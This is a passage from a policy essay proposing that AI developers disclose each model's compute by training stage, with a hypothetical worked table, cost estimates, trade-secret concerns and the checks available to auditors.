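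Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could reliably verify a slowdown. They list ways to cheat, including using chips outside the company and misclassifying research, and argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade it. They reached that figure by reasoning about possible attacks, not by auditing a real company. The size of the error also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If a company reports that 20% of its compute went to capabilities work, an error of 6% of all its compute means the true value is between 14% and 26%, while an error of 6% of the reported amount means it is between 18.8% and 21.2%.

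Deciding what counts as capabilities work may be the hardest part. For example, an experiment on making models follow instructions safely can also make them more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that doubtful cases should count as capabilities, because wrongly excluding them does more harm than wrongly including them. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave room for safety research and outside access to models. If disputes became too frequent, narrow safety work and narrow product development could lose their exemptions.

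The published totals would not show the post-training share, because pretraining and RL both count as capabilities work. The log could also split one RL run across categories, since Dean and Larsen class rollouts as internal inference. Adding fields for the training stage and the released model the job contributed to would solve this. Staff would find stages easier to classify than intentions, because engineers usually know whether a job is pretraining or RL, although midtraining would still need a fixed rule.

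### Reporting inference

The EU Code's documentation form already includes a limited measurement of inference compute. To help estimate energy use, providers report the number of operations needed for a specified task, such as generating a set number of tokens. A regulator can learn from this how much compute the model takes to run, but not how long people let it reason.

A commercial provider could easily calculate its total inference compute from its token logs. A model with 50 billion active parameters that produces 10¹² tokens a day uses about 10²³ FLOP a day, excluding attention and prompt processing. But a large total can come from many short conversations or a few very long tasks, and new abilities show up in the long tasks. A provider could instead report the fraction of tokens that comes from tasks longer than 100,000 or a million tokens. It would have to group the requests that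 belong to each task, which is difficult when an agent makes thousands of requests through several accounts.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference, and finds that the technology for 15 is already in commercial use. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. The count of 15 is optimistic because Ansari assumes that the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a powerful state that wants to cheat. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does. Nobody monitors the inference that people run on their own machines with open models.

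Testing a model at several inference budgets avoids most of these problems. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that a safety test with a fixed budget goes out of date when users can let the same model reason for longer. Regulators would get advance warning from results at several budgets, without anyone reading users' conversations.

### A minimal disclosure

To make the post-training share observable, a developer would have to publish five things about each released model:

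- **Operations by stage**, in FLOP, with RL divided into generating rollouts and updating the weights.
- **Chip-hours by stage**, with the type of chip and the number format.
- **The base model**, including who trained it, how much compute that took and which earlier releases share it.
- **Synthetic-data compute**, including teacher predictions, with the stage that used the data.
- **Test results** at several inference budgets, such as 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens per problem, with the same tools each time.

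The developer would file the disclosure at release and amend it after any update that increases post-training compute by at least 10% or clearly raises the test scores. For a model in large-scale internal use, the developer could follow Anthropic's 30-day limit.

The table gives the compute figures for a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters. The model was pretrained on 16 trillion tokens, then generated 6 trillion tokens in RL and trained on half of them. A larger teacher model generated part of the training data. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

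| Stage | FLOP | Chip-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 million | 25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 × 10²² | 33,000 | 25% |
| RL: generating rollouts | 6 × 10²³ | 3.3 million | 5% |
| RL: updating the weights | 9 × 10²³ | 1.0 million | 25% |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 10²³ | 1.1 million | 5% |

Post-training accounts for 24% of the operations and 45% of the chip time if synthetic data is excluded, so either number alone could mislead. Including synthetic data changes the share of operations to 26% if the developer used the data for fine-tuning, or 23% if the developer used it for pretraining.

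A developer could also report the base model's pretraining loss, which would help readers judge whether a new release improved through better pretraining or through later training.

### Cost and secrecy

The compute records would cost little, because companies already track chips for billing and scheduling. The tests would also cost far less than training. Running 500 problems at all three budgets would take this model about 310 chip-hours, or $620 at $2 an hour. Computing attention over such long texts could multiply that by ten or more, but training the model cost about $22 million. Agent tests that need virtual machines or human graders would cost much more, so the minimum should use problems whose answers a program can check.

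*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against accounting rules that discourage responsible risk management. If all post-training compute counted toward a developer's total, the developer might cut safety training to lower it. This disclosure sets no limit on compute, so a developer would face no direct penalty for reporting more safety training.

A stronger objection is that reporting these figures could reveal trade secrets. A rival that knew the pretraining FLOP and could guess the number of active parameters from the model's speed could work out roughly how many tokens the model was trained on. It could also compare RL compute with test scores to see whether a large RL run had been worth the money. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that an outside assessor found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at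 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its scaling policy also bars outside reviewers from publishing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

Companies do sometimes accept such disadvantages. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its position when it published its pretraining loss. As a compromise, companies could give exact figures to a regulator or auditor and rounded ones to the public. Rounded to one significant figure, the imaginary model's pretraining and post-training would be 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The public would calculate a post-training share of 29% instead of 24%, which is close enough to distinguish the model from one at 5% or 60%.

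### What an auditor could check

| Part of the disclosure | Available check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by stage | Recalculate from active parameters and token logs | Requires access to confidential model details |
| Chip-hours by stage | Compare with billing records and job schedules | Chips at other companies may be missing |
| Base model | Compare the weights before and after post-training | The base's original developer may not share its records |
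| Synthetic-data compute | Check generation logs or bills for tokens | The size of another company's model may be secret |
| Test results | Run the tests again | The developer may supply a version that performs poorly on purpose |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers cloud providers' billing records usable now, but each provider's records cover only its own chips. Software has recognised AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. That result doesn't show that the software could tell pretraining from RL. Chips that count their own operations securely would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

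Comparing the first two parts of the disclosure would expose some errors but could miss a large one. The imaginary model's RL has an overall utilisation of about 10%. If the developer reported only a quarter of its RL operations, the implied utilisation would fall to 2.4%, which is still within the range for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. That error would cut the published post-training share from 24% to 8%, so an auditor would also need the token logs.

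Someone with continuing access inside the company could check these logs more easily than an auditor who visits after release. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to require evaluators with employee-like access. Dean and Larsen suggest that, until such a law exists, companies put their compute disclosures in the safety frameworks SB 53 requires. California already prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow those frameworks, so a company that promised accurate stage-by-stage figures could face a penalty for publishing false ones.
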